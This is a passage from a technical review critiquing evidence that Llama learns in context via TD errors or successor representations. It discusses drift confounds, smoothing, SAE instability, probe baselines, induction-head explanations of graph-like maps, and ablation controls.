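If Llama's activity varies in about 50 dimensions and the signal in 15, this gives 0.06 when there are 401 independent steps and 0.34 when there are 50. Slow signals therefore have an advantage here too.

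The random-reward control is better evidence that the search and the gradual change in values can't fully explain the match in the grid world. Its values also changed gradually and were compared using the same search, but they matched Llama's latents less well than the values of the learner with the true rewards. The graph task has no comparable control.

### Slow drift in brain recordings

Slow signals are a long-standing problem in neuroscience. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated a learner choosing between two options whose reward probabilities changed over four blocks of trials. They also simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and had no connection with the task. A standard analysis classified 42% of these neurons as representing the value of one option, when just under 10% would be expected by chance. In recordings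 from unrelated experiments, 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats also appeared to represent the simulated values.

Doubling the number of blocks did not reduce the share of false matches. The significance test assumes that trials are independent, so weaker correlations pass it as the number of trials grows.

Their remedy was to compare each neuron with the values from its own session and with those from other sessions. A neuron counts as a value neuron only if the match with its own session is unusually strong. This cut false matches among drifting neurons to about 10%, while still detecting 29% of the simulated neurons that did represent a value. In recordings from the basal ganglia of rats, the share of apparent value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. A reply, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, defends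 the existence of such neurons but accepts that slow fluctuations in both neural activity and values make a genuine correlation hard to demonstrate.

*Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) compared several tests on simulated drifting signals, some related and some not. The pseudosession method performed best, but it requires one of the signals to come from a random process that the experimenter controls. As The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* explains, the experimenter generates many new versions of the random signal by the original rules, correlates the recorded activity with each, and checks whether the original signal correlates more strongly than nearly all the new ones. The article also describes a satirical 2021 study by Guido Meijer in which 70% of the neurons in mouse brains correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency.

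The graph task suits this method because the experimenter generates the random walk. A researcher could generate 1,000 new walks on the same graph, run both reference learners on each, and search Llama's original activity for the best-matching latents every time. The 1,000 maxima would show how much of the 0.60 comes from the search, the averaging and the drift combined. However, a signal from the original walk would produce a higher correlation than these maxima if Llama's activity reflected that walk in any way, for example by marking the current word. A higher correlation would therefore show that the activity is related to the walk, but would not establish TD learning.

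### Unequal preparation

The comparison was probably between an averaged TD error and unsmoothed surprise, and smoothing can greatly affect a correlation. If a latent perfectly tracks the average surprise over the last k steps, and successive surprises are independent, its correlation with the latest surprise is 1/√k. That is 0.5 for k = 4 and 0.18 for k = 31. The reported correlation is also 0.18, so a network that kept an excellent running average of surprise could have produced it. The researchers' reason for averaging the TD error applies equally to surprise.

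Comparing the learned tables avoids this problem, since neither the SR nor the transition matrix T is an averaged error. The SR still has the higher correlation, 0.62 against 0.49. This is probably the best evidence in the graph task that the SR's advantage is not just a product of smoothing. But the gap is 0.13 instead of 0.42. It is also evidence only about what Llama represents, so it doesn't show how Llama learned that representation.

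The correlation with T suggests another problem with the surprise result. Once a learner knows the graph, the surprise entry for a state correlates at 0.71 with that state's entry in the current row of T. If the researchers paired each move's surprise with the activity just before the move, a latent could match surprise only through T, because that activity can't depend on where the walk goes next. A latent that correlates at 0.49 with T should then correlate at 0.49 × 0.71 = 0.35 with surprise, about twice the reported value.

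The first few surprises might account for the difference. Programmers often avoid infinite surprises by replacing zero probabilities with a tiny number. If that number is one in a million, a new transition has a surprise of 13.8, ten times the usual 1.39. Each state has four neighbours the walk can arrive from, so its surprise entry spikes four times in a run. These four steps make up over 90% of the entry's variance, and the expected correlation falls from 0.35 to about 0.16. If the replacement is one in a thousand, the correlation falls to 0.22.

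This is only a possible explanation, since the study's handling of zeros is unknown. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the table is fully learned. But it shows that a theoretically irrelevant programming choice could halve the score of the model-based alternative. Repeating the analysis with positive starting counts, or without the first visit to each transition, would quickly settle the matter.

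### Latents that mark a place

A latent can correlate with an error signal without being one. The SR's TD error and state surprise both depend on where the walk has just gone, so even a latent that only marks a word or a community will correlate with them. The table gives these correlations for an ordinary member of a community, such as the horse, with fully learned tables, activity recorded just after each move, and no averaging.

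| What the latent marks | SR's TD error for the horse | State surprise for the horse |
|---|---|---|
| The walk has just reached the horse | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| The walk is in the horse's community | 0.41 | 0.55 |

A simple word detector can produce most of the 0.60 correlation without any prediction or learning. But both kinds of latent match surprise better than they match the TD error, and Demircan and colleagues found the opposite. Marking places therefore can't explain the reported gap by itself. The averaging, the treatment of zeros, or an SAE that had failed to capture the relevant words would also have to contribute.

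Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, suggest a stricter test for brain signals by checking that a supposed prediction error correlates with each of its components. For the SR, the error for the horse goes up with the new state's entry and down with the old state's. A researcher can put the two entries into a regression as separate terms. A latent that carries the error should have a positive weight on the new entry and a negative weight of about the same size on the old one. There is no reason to expect the negative weight for a latent that marks the community.

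The same confusion can arise with values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that has no values. It stores one number that determines its probability of choosing each option, and rewards raise or lower that number. They then fitted a Q-learner to its choices and calculated values from the fit. The standard analysis classified 38% of the simulated neurons that represented the choice probability as value neurons, because they correlated significantly with exactly one of these values. A reference learner always provides values to correlate with, even if the system has none. In the two-step task, Llama could likewise have learned a tendency to choose left or right without estimating how many points each choice would bring.

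### A small set of rivals

The graph comparison included only an SR learned by TD and a transition matrix learned by counting, which differ both in what they store and in how they learn it. It did not include an SR learned by counting or a transition matrix learned by TD.

| | Stores T | Stores the SR |
|---|---|---|
| Learns by counting | Tested (0.49) | Not tested |
| Learns from errors | Not tested | Tested (0.62) |

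A learner in the top right cell is model-based, because it calculates the SR from counted transitions. If Llama worked this way, the SR would still correlate better than T. As it stands, the comparison favours an SR-like representation over a table of neighbours, but it can't show that Llama learned this representation by TD.

The learner in the bottom left cell moves each row of T a little toward the state that came next. It learns from prediction errors but estimates transitions, so it is model-based too. Its error is a vector with an entry for every state, and this vector might match Llama's activity better than the logarithmic surprise did.

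Each class of learner also has many possible settings, and a poor result for one setting doesn't rule out the class. Wilson and Niv worked out how much the learning rate matters in a simple case, where a learner repeatedly predicts a reward drawn from a fixed distribution. If two such learners have learning rates α₁ and α₂, the correlation between their prediction errors is

(α₁ + α₂) √[(2 − α₁)(2 − α₂)] / [2(α₁ + α₂ − α₁α₂)]

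For learning rates of 0.05 and 0.5, the correlation is 0.90. Even in the most extreme case, with one rate near 0 and the other at 1, it is about 0.71. The researchers confirmed this insensitivity to the learning rate in brain scans of 16 people. For most of them, the log-likelihood of the scan data differed by less than 2 between the best and worst learning rates.

Wilson and Niv call this good news because a researcher can find an error signal without knowing the right learning rate. They also call it bad news, because a region or latent that responds only to reward will look much like one that computes errors. A learner with a rate near 0 hardly changes its prediction, so its "error" is roughly the reward minus a constant. Llama's latents in the grid world may be an example, since they also correlated highly with the errors of the learner that ignores future rewards.

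When rewards drift over time, however, errors can depend much more on the learning rate, and *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI* argues that careful fitting matters in computational psychiatry. In the graph task, the amount of replay and the treatment of zeros probably matter more than the learning rate. A fair comparison would try a range of reasonable settings for each learner, choose each learner's best setting on some of the data and report the results on the rest.

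### Whether another autoencoder would find the same latents

SAEs trained from different random starting weights can learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. Only 30% of the latents in one SAE had a close counterpart in the other for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with about 33,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Many of the unmatched latents still had clear interpretations, so a latent that looks meaningful may not appear in an SAE trained from different starting weights.

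Demircan and colleagues used a more reliable type of SAE for Llama, with ReLU units and an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found greater overlap between SAEs of this design than between SAEs of the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of latents active. Smaller SAEs also overlapped more, and earlier work on GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents reappeared in small ReLU SAEs.

The amount of training data is more worrying. Twenty runs of 401 steps provide 8,020 activity vectors for 8,192 latents, slightly less than one per latent. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens for their Pythia SAEs, about 244,000 per latent. Since only a few dozen of Llama's latents varied, each of those had perhaps 160 vectors, but these came from only 20 walks, so the latents may partly reflect peculiarities of those walks.

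*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. The team trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappeared across them. The average was about 75%, but most latents reappeared almost always or almost never. Removing the latents that rarely reappeared had little effect on GPT-2's predictions. As a group, these latents covered much the same region of activity space in every SAE, which suggests that different SAEs divide the same information differently.

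If this holds for Llama, the TD-like information could be stable even if the best latent changes. A new SAE might split that information between two latents, each with a lower correlation, and the reported 0.60 would fall even though Llama hadn't changed. The original SAE could have split surprise in the same way. Researchers can check by retraining the SAE from perhaps ten sets of starting weights, and by predicting each signal from all the latents together instead of only the best one.

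Testing a network with random weights is another useful check. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers still produced latents with plausible interpretations. The risk of a misleading match is especially clear in the graph task. A random attention layer tends to spread its attention fairly evenly over earlier tokens, so its output contains a rough average of the words so far. With little replay, the SR's averaged TD error also mostly reflects how often each state has appeared, so an untrained transformer might match it quite well. If it did, part of the 0.60 would reflect what attention does by default, not anything Llama learned.

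### A fairer comparison

A repeat of the graph experiment could deal with most of these objections at modest cost:

1. **Choose the task by simulation.** Run all four learners from the table of rivals on candidate graphs before running Llama, and keep a graph on which their signals differ. Unequal transition probabilities help, because a graph where every move has a probability of 1/4 makes surprise an exact linear combination of the SR's error and a row of T. Changing one connection halfway through helps too, because TD without replay then leaves out-of-date rows in the SR.

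2. **Reuse the same 15 words in every run, but rearrange them on the graph.** Train the SAEs and choose the latents on half the runs, then measure the correlations on the other half. A latent that follows the error for "horse" should still do so when the horse has new neighbours.

3. **Smooth every signal in the same way.** Use windows of 1, 4 and 10 transitions and the whole history for all the learners, and report the results for each window. Pair each signal with activity from both before and after the move.

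4. **Put the competing signals into one regression.** Include the current word, the community and the share of visits so far as further predictors. The useful result is how much worse the prediction for held-out runs becomes when the TD error is left out, compared with leaving out surprise.

5. **Repeat everything on new walks and on an untrained transformer.** These two baselines show how much of each result comes from the search and from the architecture.

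The regression tests whether surprise explains any of a latent's variance beyond what the TD error explains, which the original analysis did not test. Suppose one latent has a correlation of 0.60 with the TD error and 0.18 with surprise. If the two signals have a correlation of 0.30 with each other, surprise adds nothing, because the TD error alone would produce a correlation of 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. If the signals are uncorrelated, surprise explains about another 3% of the latent's variance. The original results can't distinguish these cases, partly because each signal had its own best latent.

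### Model recovery

Even a careful analysis may give the wrong answer, and the only direct way to find out is to try it on systems whose algorithm is known, which is called model recovery. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's simulations are a partial example. The standard analysis picked out 42% of the neurons that represented a value and 42% of those that drifted at random, so a positive result did not help distinguish the two.

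For the graph task, a researcher could generate artificial activity from each known learner, mix it with word information and noise, and analyze it with the same SAEs and correlations used on Llama's activity. Small transformers would be a more realistic test. The hand-written TD transformer of Wang, Blaser and colleagues and the counting transformer of Zhao and colleagues both compute values. With a reward of 1 for the horse and 0 elsewhere, those values are one column of the SR.

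The table shows what the results might look like with 100 systems of each kind. All the numbers are invented.

| True algorithm | Analysis favours TD | Analysis favours counting | No clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR learned by TD | 90 | 4 | 6 |
| SR calculated from counts | 85 | 9 | 6 |
| T learned by counting | 35 | 55 | 10 |
| No learning, only a running average of words | 60 | 5 | 35 |

The first row shows that the analysis recognises 90% of TD learners, but a researcher studying Llama doesn't know which row applies and has to read down the column. The analysis favours TD in 270 cases, and only 90 of them are TD learners. If the four algorithms were equally likely beforehand, a result in favour of TD would raise the probability of TD learning from 25% to 33%.

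Suppose the fairer comparison changed the first column to 80, 10, 5 and 5. It would miss more of the real TD learners, but a result in favour of TD would now make TD learning 80% probable. Most of the improvement would come from the second and fourth rows, which is why the changed connection and the untrained transformer are worth the effort. These percentages would apply to Llama only as far as the simulated systems resemble it, and the table would omit any algorithm that nobody thought to simulate.

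## Finding transition structure in the representations

Correlating latents with a reference learner's signals is an indirect way to find out what a network has learned. A more direct way is to train a probe to read the transition matrix T from the network's activity. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the network has learned T. The probe might be reading something the network computed from T, or the probe itself might have learned T.

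### One row or the whole matrix

Suppose a language model reads a random walk on the 15-word community graph and the latest word is "horse". To predict well, it has to give about equal probability to the four neighbours of "horse". Those probabilities are one row of T. Any accurate predictor must have this row somewhere near its output, however it learned it, so decoding the row adds little to what the model's accuracy already shows. It is more interesting to test whether a probe can also decode the other 14 rows while the walk is at "horse", for example which words follow "cake".

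Even this proves nothing in a single graph, because T is the same at every step, so the probe can store all 225 entries in its own weights and ignore the activity. A control task can check for this. The researcher gives each word four randomly chosen "neighbours" and trains the same kind of probe to predict them. If the probe does about as well on these as on the real neighbours, it is memorising.

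A stronger check is to train the probe on some arrangements of the words and test it on others, where anything it memorised is wrong. The researcher should also train a probe on a simple summary of the prompt, such as a list of recent transitions. A flexible probe could count the transitions itself, so a probe trained on the network's activity has to do better than this baseline. Even a probe that passes every check might be converting the successor representation (SR) into T, as explained earlier.

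To test for something more abstract than T, Demircan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise the graph's bottleneck states, then tested it on a run it had not seen. The words were assigned at random in every run, so memorising them could not help. The classifier succeeded from about block 20 of Llama's 80 blocks and did best around the middle of the network. Llama does not need to identify bottleneck states to predict the next word, which makes this result more convincing than decoding the current row.

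A summary of the prompt might still explain some of it, because an ordinary state in this graph has a 16% chance of having also appeared three steps earlier, compared with 9% for a bottleneck. Activity that only marked recent repeats would therefore help a little in identifying bottlenecks.

### State transitions in a robot controller

*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) uses a raw-input baseline on a network that controls a robot arm. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, takes an image and a written instruction and produces the arm's next movement. It was trained to imitate recorded movements, with no separate objective for predicting what the camera would see next.

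The researchers averaged the network's input vectors over the whole image to get one vector per time step. They then trained probes to predict how this vector would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. Predicting the change is harder than predicting the future vector, which is nearly the same as the current one. The data came from 400 episodes, about 67,000 steps. The researchers split the data chronologically so that most near-identical neighbouring frames stayed on the same side of the split.

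Across the four sets of tasks, the best probes explained 9% to 18% of the variance one step ahead and 52% to 67% thirty steps ahead. Probes using the network's internal activity always did better than those using only the input vectors. The middle layers worked best, and an early checkpoint of OpenVLA showed little sign of the effect. Molinari and colleagues conclude that the network has an implicit world model.

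A simpler explanation is that the internal activity contains the movement OpenVLA is about to make, and the averaged image does not. A probe can learn from its own training data how the picture changes when the arm moves left, so the network needs only to choose the movement, which a purely model-free policy also does. A fairer baseline would give the probe the image, the instruction and the chosen movement. If the activity still predicted the change better than this baseline, that would be much stronger evidence that OpenVLA predicts the consequences of its movements.

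The significance tests do not address this. The researchers shuffled the targets 100 times for each of 123 probes, and no probe did as well on the shuffled targets. But shuffling also breaks up the slow changes within an episode, so it has the same weakness as the standard tests on drifting brain signals. The confidence intervals are better because the researchers computed them by resampling blocks of consecutive steps. OpenVLA also sees only the current step, so any information it has about transitions comes from its weights, and the experiment doesn't test learning from a prompt.

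### Beliefs about hidden states

Sometimes a network cannot observe the state and has to infer it. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Riechers and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example, a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees a 1 should assign probability 2/3 to the random digit coming next, because the fixed 1 is twice as likely as the random digit to have produced it. The observer will know the exact position in the process if another 1 follows, but a 0 leaves two positions equally likely.

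These probabilities are the observer's belief state. After each new symbol x, the belief in hidden state j is

b′(j) ∝ Σ b(i) P(x, j | i)

where the sum runs over the old hidden states i, and P(x, j | i) is the probability of producing x and moving to j. The update needs the transition probabilities but no rewards. A network that carried it out would be using a model of its environment, even though it had no values to compute.

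The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states and three symbols. The belief states of an ideal observer of this process form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream recovered this fractal closely, and the recovered version became sharper over training. When the researchers shuffled which input went with which belief, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle, so it could not have produced the fractal by itself.

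For this process, though, beliefs are hard to separate from predictions. Its symmetry makes the probability of each symbol a linear function of the belief in the matching hidden state, roughly 0.11 + 0.66 times that belief. The transformer was trained to output those probabilities, so something close to them must be present just before the output. Other experiments that the researchers mention are more persuasive. In these, several beliefs imply the same next-symbol probabilities, and the researchers found the belief geometry spread over earlier layers, where the network still keeps distinctions it doesn't need to predict the next symbol.

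A fractal can also arise without beliefs. If we assign each symbol a corner of a triangle and move a point halfway to that corner whenever the symbol appears, the point traces the Sierpinski triangle, a well-known fractal. Yet the point's position is only an average of the corners that gives recent symbols more weight. This average would be a good raw-input baseline for the regression.

Shai and colleagues also say that they tested whether the belief states are present, but not whether the network moves between them as the update rule requires. The transition probabilities were the same in every training sequence, so the transformer could store them in its weights. It inferred where it was in a familiar process, whereas Llama has to learn an unfamiliar graph from the prompt.

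### Attention heads that count transitions

Researchers know of a mechanism for learning transitions from a prompt. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences that each came from a different random transition matrix, usually with two or three states, so the networks had to estimate each matrix from its sequence.

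Two attention layers are enough. In the first, each token attends to the one before it and stores a copy. In the second, the current token attends to every position whose stored copy matches it, and averages the tokens at those positions. Take the sequence A B A C A B A. The last A matches the positions just after the earlier As, which contain B, C and B, so the network predicts B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. The trained networks had this attention pattern, and their predictions came close to those of an ideal learner. With a uniform prior over transition matrices, an ideal learner adds one to each count:

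estimate of T(i, j) = (c(i, j) + 1) / (N(i) + k)

Here c(i, j) is the number of observed transitions from i to j, N(i) is the total from i, and k is the number of states.

Earlier work called such attention heads induction heads, and they are common in large language models. During training, the small networks first predicted all symbols equally, then predicted whichever symbols were frequent in the sequence, and finally switched quite suddenly to counting transitions. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses how these heads emerge in a simplified two-layer transformer. It proves that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and finds that three of those dimensions account for the emergence of the head. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length.

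A network that estimates transitions on demand may never hold a complete transition matrix. The rows it is not using exist only as pairs of neighbouring words spread across the earlier positions. A probe for the whole matrix in one activity vector could therefore fail even though the network learns by counting.

The training data also affect the result. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the 2024 study assumed unlimited data and did not test robustness to changes in the distribution of transition matrices. A network trained on only a few matrices could store them all and infer which one applies, which is closer to belief updating than to counting.

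### Words that arrange themselves like a graph

Large language models also develop representations that look much more like a map. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" on a 4 × 4 grid and prompted Llama 3.1 8B with a long random walk over it. They averaged the activity for each word over its recent occurrences and used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Early in the prompt, the words showed no trace of the grid. After enough steps, plotting the words on the first two components in the later layers gave a slightly distorted version of the grid.

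The researchers found similar results with rings and hexagonal grids, and in other Llama and Gemma models. When they rearranged the days of the week into a new ring, the usual weekly circle stayed in the first two components and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

To measure the effect, they used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words:

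E = Σ A(i, j) ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

A(i, j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and hᵢ is the average vector for word i. The energy reached its minimum shortly before Llama's predictions began to improve rapidly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict.

They also considered whether Llama was merely copying neighbours it had already seen. Their copying baseline assumes perfect performance on any word that has appeared once, or twice in a second version. On a 16-word grid, the one-appearance version would be 99.8% accurate after 100 words, while Llama needs roughly 1,000 words to reach 90%. The baseline therefore can't explain Llama's learning curve, but this comparison rules out only a perfect copier. A head that copies unreliably, and becomes more confident with repetition, would also learn more slowly than the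 baseline.

### A simpler explanation of the map

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) tested the copying explanation by ablating attention heads in the same Llama model. It identified two groups of heads from their behaviour on repeated random text. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one, and induction heads attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

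| Heads set to zero | Accuracy on the grid | Grid visible in the word vectors? |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 0.40 | Yes |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 | No |

In the third row, Llama kept the map and still predicted badly, so the map alone is not enough for good predictions. Previous-token heads seem to be needed for both the map and the predictions, which could explain why they improve at around the same time.

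These heads could create the map as a side effect. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour of the current one. If a head adds some of the previous word's vector to the current word's, then averaging over many occurrences of "apple" gives the vector for "apple" plus some of the average of its neighbours' vectors. The post simulated this with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. They showed no structure at first, but PCA recovered a clear grid after the average of each vector's neighbours was added to it once.

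The imitation is crude, because a real attention head transforms a vector before adding it. It also doesn't explain why the map appears late when previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) give a more complete account in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They assume that each word attends to a fixed set of other words, such as its neighbours, in proportion to how often those words have appeared. Different occurrences of a word then converge on a common vector, with deviations that shrink like 1/√k at position k. Each layer replaces a word's vector with a transformed average of its neighbours' vectors, and repeated averaging leaves mainly patterns that vary smoothly over the graph.

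Yang and colleagues assume the attention pattern rather than derive it, but they report that their assumptions account for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models. According to their theory, the map forms gradually along the prompt and from layer to layer, without a separate search for the graph's structure.

### Whether the model uses the map

A by-product could still influence later computation. In a preliminary test, Park and colleagues changed the first two principal components of the last word's vector to match those of another word. On the ring, Llama's most likely next word was then a neighbour of that other word in 61% of cases, compared with 20% without the change. Changing three components raised the figure to 77%. These components therefore affect the prediction, but they also help to identify the word, so changing them might simply make the induction heads look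 up the other word's successors.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether models could use the same maps more flexibly. The model continued the walk either immediately or after several tokens of instructions. The models formed maps of the graphs but often could not use them. A planner with a stored transition matrix should not be disrupted so easily, although a failure to follow the instructions could look similar.

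Not all the evidence favours simple copying. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two competing graphs in one prompt and found both structures at the same time, in orthogonal sets of principal components. They think copying local transitions cannot easily explain this, and argue that structure inference and induction circuits operate in parallel. Copying the next word does not by itself explain the two structures, but neighbour averaging might. If the two graphs arrange the same words in unrelated ways, their smooth patterns will be nearly uncorrelated, and averaging over a mixed prompt should preserve both.

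Kowalyshyn and colleagues also changed the model's preference between the graphs by steering its activity along a direction that distinguishes them. Random directions of the same size did not have this effect, nor did directions computed from shuffled labels. This is good evidence that the model uses information about which graph applies, but it doesn't show how the model learned either graph.

### The SR's geometry without TD errors

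Neighbour averaging can produce the same geometry as an SR, so it matters for the comparison between the SR and T in Llama 3 70B. The 15-state graph shows this exactly. If we give each state a number and then replace each number with the average of its four neighbours' numbers, some patterns of numbers change only in scale. These patterns are the eigenvectors of T, and each is multiplied by its eigenvalue, λ.

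The two patterns that distinguish the communities have an eigenvalue of 0.892. Averaging over neighbours hardly shrinks them, because most of a state's neighbours belong to its own community. Since the SR is M = I + γT + γ²T² + …, it has the same patterns as T, but with strengths of 1/(1 − γλ), where λ is a pattern's eigenvalue in T. Adding the neighbours' average to each state's vector multiplies a pattern by 1 + λ, so four rounds multiply it by (1 + λ)⁴.

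| Patterns | Number of patterns | Strength in T | Strength in the SR (discount 0.99) | Strength after four rounds of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same value everywhere | 1 | 1 | 100 | 16 |
| Differences between communities | 2 | 0.892 | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| Finer differences | 2 | 0.159 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Finer differences | 8 | −0.25 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Finer differences | 2 | −0.551 | 0.65 | 0.04 |

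PCA subtracts the mean, which removes the pattern in the first row. In T, the community patterns are 1.6 times as strong as the next strongest remaining pattern, ignoring signs. They are 7.2 times as strong in the SR and 7.1 times as strong after four rounds of averaging. Averaging therefore gives random word vectors almost the same emphasis on communities as the SR, without using a TD error. The number of rounds acts like the discount. An SR with a discount of 0.9 has a ratio of 4.35, the same as three rounds of averaging.

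CKA, the similarity measure that Demircan and colleagues used to check their result, would not reveal the difference. Suppose the walk visits all states equally often and the random word vectors start out uncorrelated. Before any averaging, their CKA is 0.40 with the SR and 0.60 with T. After one round, the values are 0.91 and 0.90. After four rounds, CKA is above 0.99 with the SR and 0.92 with T, so a researcher would conclude that the network represents an SR. Dirichlet energy can't separate them either, because in this graph a pattern's energy is proportional to 1 − λ, so low energy means only that the smooth patterns dominate.

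Each round of averaging weights the neighbours by how often they have appeared next to the word, so it is closer to counting transitions than to TD learning. It isn't clear whether this happens in Llama 3 70B, because the head ablations used a smaller model and a grid, and the words in Demircan and colleagues' prompts were separated by commas. In those prompts, a head that attends to the previous token would attend to a comma, so the neighbouring word's vector would need an extra step to reach the current word. But we can't tell from SR-like geometry alone which rule produced it.

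### Watching the representation form

The way the geometry develops is more informative. An SR learned by TD without replay passes information back one step at a time, so the community patterns should take many events to outgrow the finer ones. If a transformer averages over neighbours, the number of rounds of averaging depends on its depth. The ratio should then rise from layer to layer, and level off along the prompt once the model has seen most of each word's neighbours. A researcher could measure the ratio in every layer after 50, 100, 200 and 400 words, and compare the curves with those of simulated learners.

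Changing the order of events provides another test. Park and colleagues' ring prompts consisted of separate pairs of neighbouring words, so an experimenter can shuffle the pairs without changing any transition count. With the pairs A B and B C, as in the eight-episode example, a TD learner without replay learns that A leads on to C only if B C comes before A B, while a learner that computes the SR from counts learns it in either order.

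A transformer that averages could show an order effect too, because the vector at an early A can't include anything that came later. The next appearance of A should separate the two explanations. If the prompt has since shown that B leads somewhere new, a TD learner closes only a fixed fraction of the gap each time it leaves A, and at a learning rate of 0.05 it needs about 14 visits to get halfway. A network that recomputes its vectors from the whole prompt can make most of the adjustment on the first visit.

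## Interventions and tracing what the model reads when it decides

How a representation forms can narrow down the possible learning rules, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses the representation. So far, most interventions on features that resemble TD errors have been ablations. These show fairly convincingly that some of the features matter, but it is much harder to show that a feature is an error the network learns from.

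### Removing the TD-like latents from Llama

Demircan and colleagues ablated their best TD-like latents in all three tasks. In the two-step task, they ablated a single latent in block 34. Before each choice, they passed the block's activity through the sparse autoencoder (SAE), set the latent to zero and put the SAE's reconstruction back into Llama. Llama then earned significantly fewer points, and its choices looked less like those of a Q-learner. When they multiplied the latent by −10 instead, the latents in later blocks also correlated less with Q-values and TD errors. In the grid world, they zeroed four latents in four different blocks to get a stronger effect, and Llama became significantly worse at predicting the agents' moves.

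The control in these two tasks was to zero the latents least correlated with the TD error in the same blocks. This did not make Llama's choices in the two-step task less like Q-learning, and it barely changed its predictions in the grid world. Assuming the control activity went through the same SAE, imperfect reconstruction can't explain the damage from zeroing the TD latents.

But a latent with a very low correlation may also have very little effect. Zeroing a latent changes the residual stream by the latent's activity times its output direction, so zeroing one that is active on 1% of steps leaves the other 99% unchanged. A better control would be active about as often as the TD latent, and removing it would change the residual stream by about as much. Ideally, it would also track something else the task requires, such as the latest reward or the current state. If removing that latent did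 just as much harm, the ablation would provide little evidence about TD errors in particular.

Zero is also a strange value to choose for an error signal. A TD error can be positive or negative, while these latents can only be zero or positive. Suppose a latent has an activity of 3 when the error is zero, and its activity changes by 1 for each point of error. Setting it to zero then doesn't remove the error. It imitates an error of −3 at every step, and a TD learner with a learning rate of 0.1 would lower a value by 0.3 on every visit, without end. If the latent instead responds only to positive errors, zeroing it leaves the negative ones in place. To switch off learning, the researcher would have to set the latent to its usual activity for an error of zero. (Multiplying by −10 is harder still to interpret, because it gives the latent negative values that it never has in normal operation.)

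### The drop in accuracy on the graph

In the graph task, zeroing the best TD latent, in block 64, lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, against a ceiling of 25%. Predicting a true neighbour is correct a quarter of the time, so the share of predictions that were true neighbours fell from about 97% to about 76%. The accuracy after ablation was also below the 22.5% that a predictor would score by choosing at random among the other members of the current community. The ablation therefore substantially hurt performance, but Demircan and colleagues describe no control latent for this task, so some of the drop could come from the SAE's reconstruction.

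The drop also occurs in an unexpected place if the latent is the TD error of the successor representation (SR). If the walk moves from "horse" to "gift", the error corrects the row for "horse", but Llama's next prediction depends on the row for "gift". Removing the error should therefore harm predictions on later visits to "horse" without affecting the next prediction. With replay, the same step would also correct other rows, so this separation would be less clean. An average accuracy for the whole run combines immediate and delayed harm.

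A researcher could separate the two explanations by starting the ablation late, say after 300 words, when Llama already predicts almost perfectly. If the latent only drives learning, accuracy should stay near 24%, since little is left to learn. If accuracy drops at once, the latent probably carries something Llama needs for the current prediction, such as the list of neighbours. This test assumes that Llama stores what it has learned, because a network that relearns everything at each new word would fail immediately in either case.

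After the ablation, latents in later blocks matched the SR less well, but their match with the TD error soon recovered. If Llama computed its TD errors from an SR, damaging the SR should have damaged the errors too. Later blocks may rebuild the TD-like signal from other tokens. Or perhaps the signal never depended on the SR and reflects something simpler, such as how often each word has appeared, which would also correlate with the averaged TD error.

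The graph's communities also looked distorted in block 65, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so anything removed in block 64 will still be largely missing one block later, whether or not block 65 uses it.

### Value neurons in reasoning models

Xu and colleagues found much larger effects when they ablated "value neurons", the coordinates their probe relied on most to predict success. They zeroed the top 1% of coordinates (about 36) in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested the model on the 500 problems of MATH500. The unmodified model solved 75.2% of them. The table shows the percentage solved after each ablation.

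| Layer | Value neurons | Random coordinates | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 73.4 |

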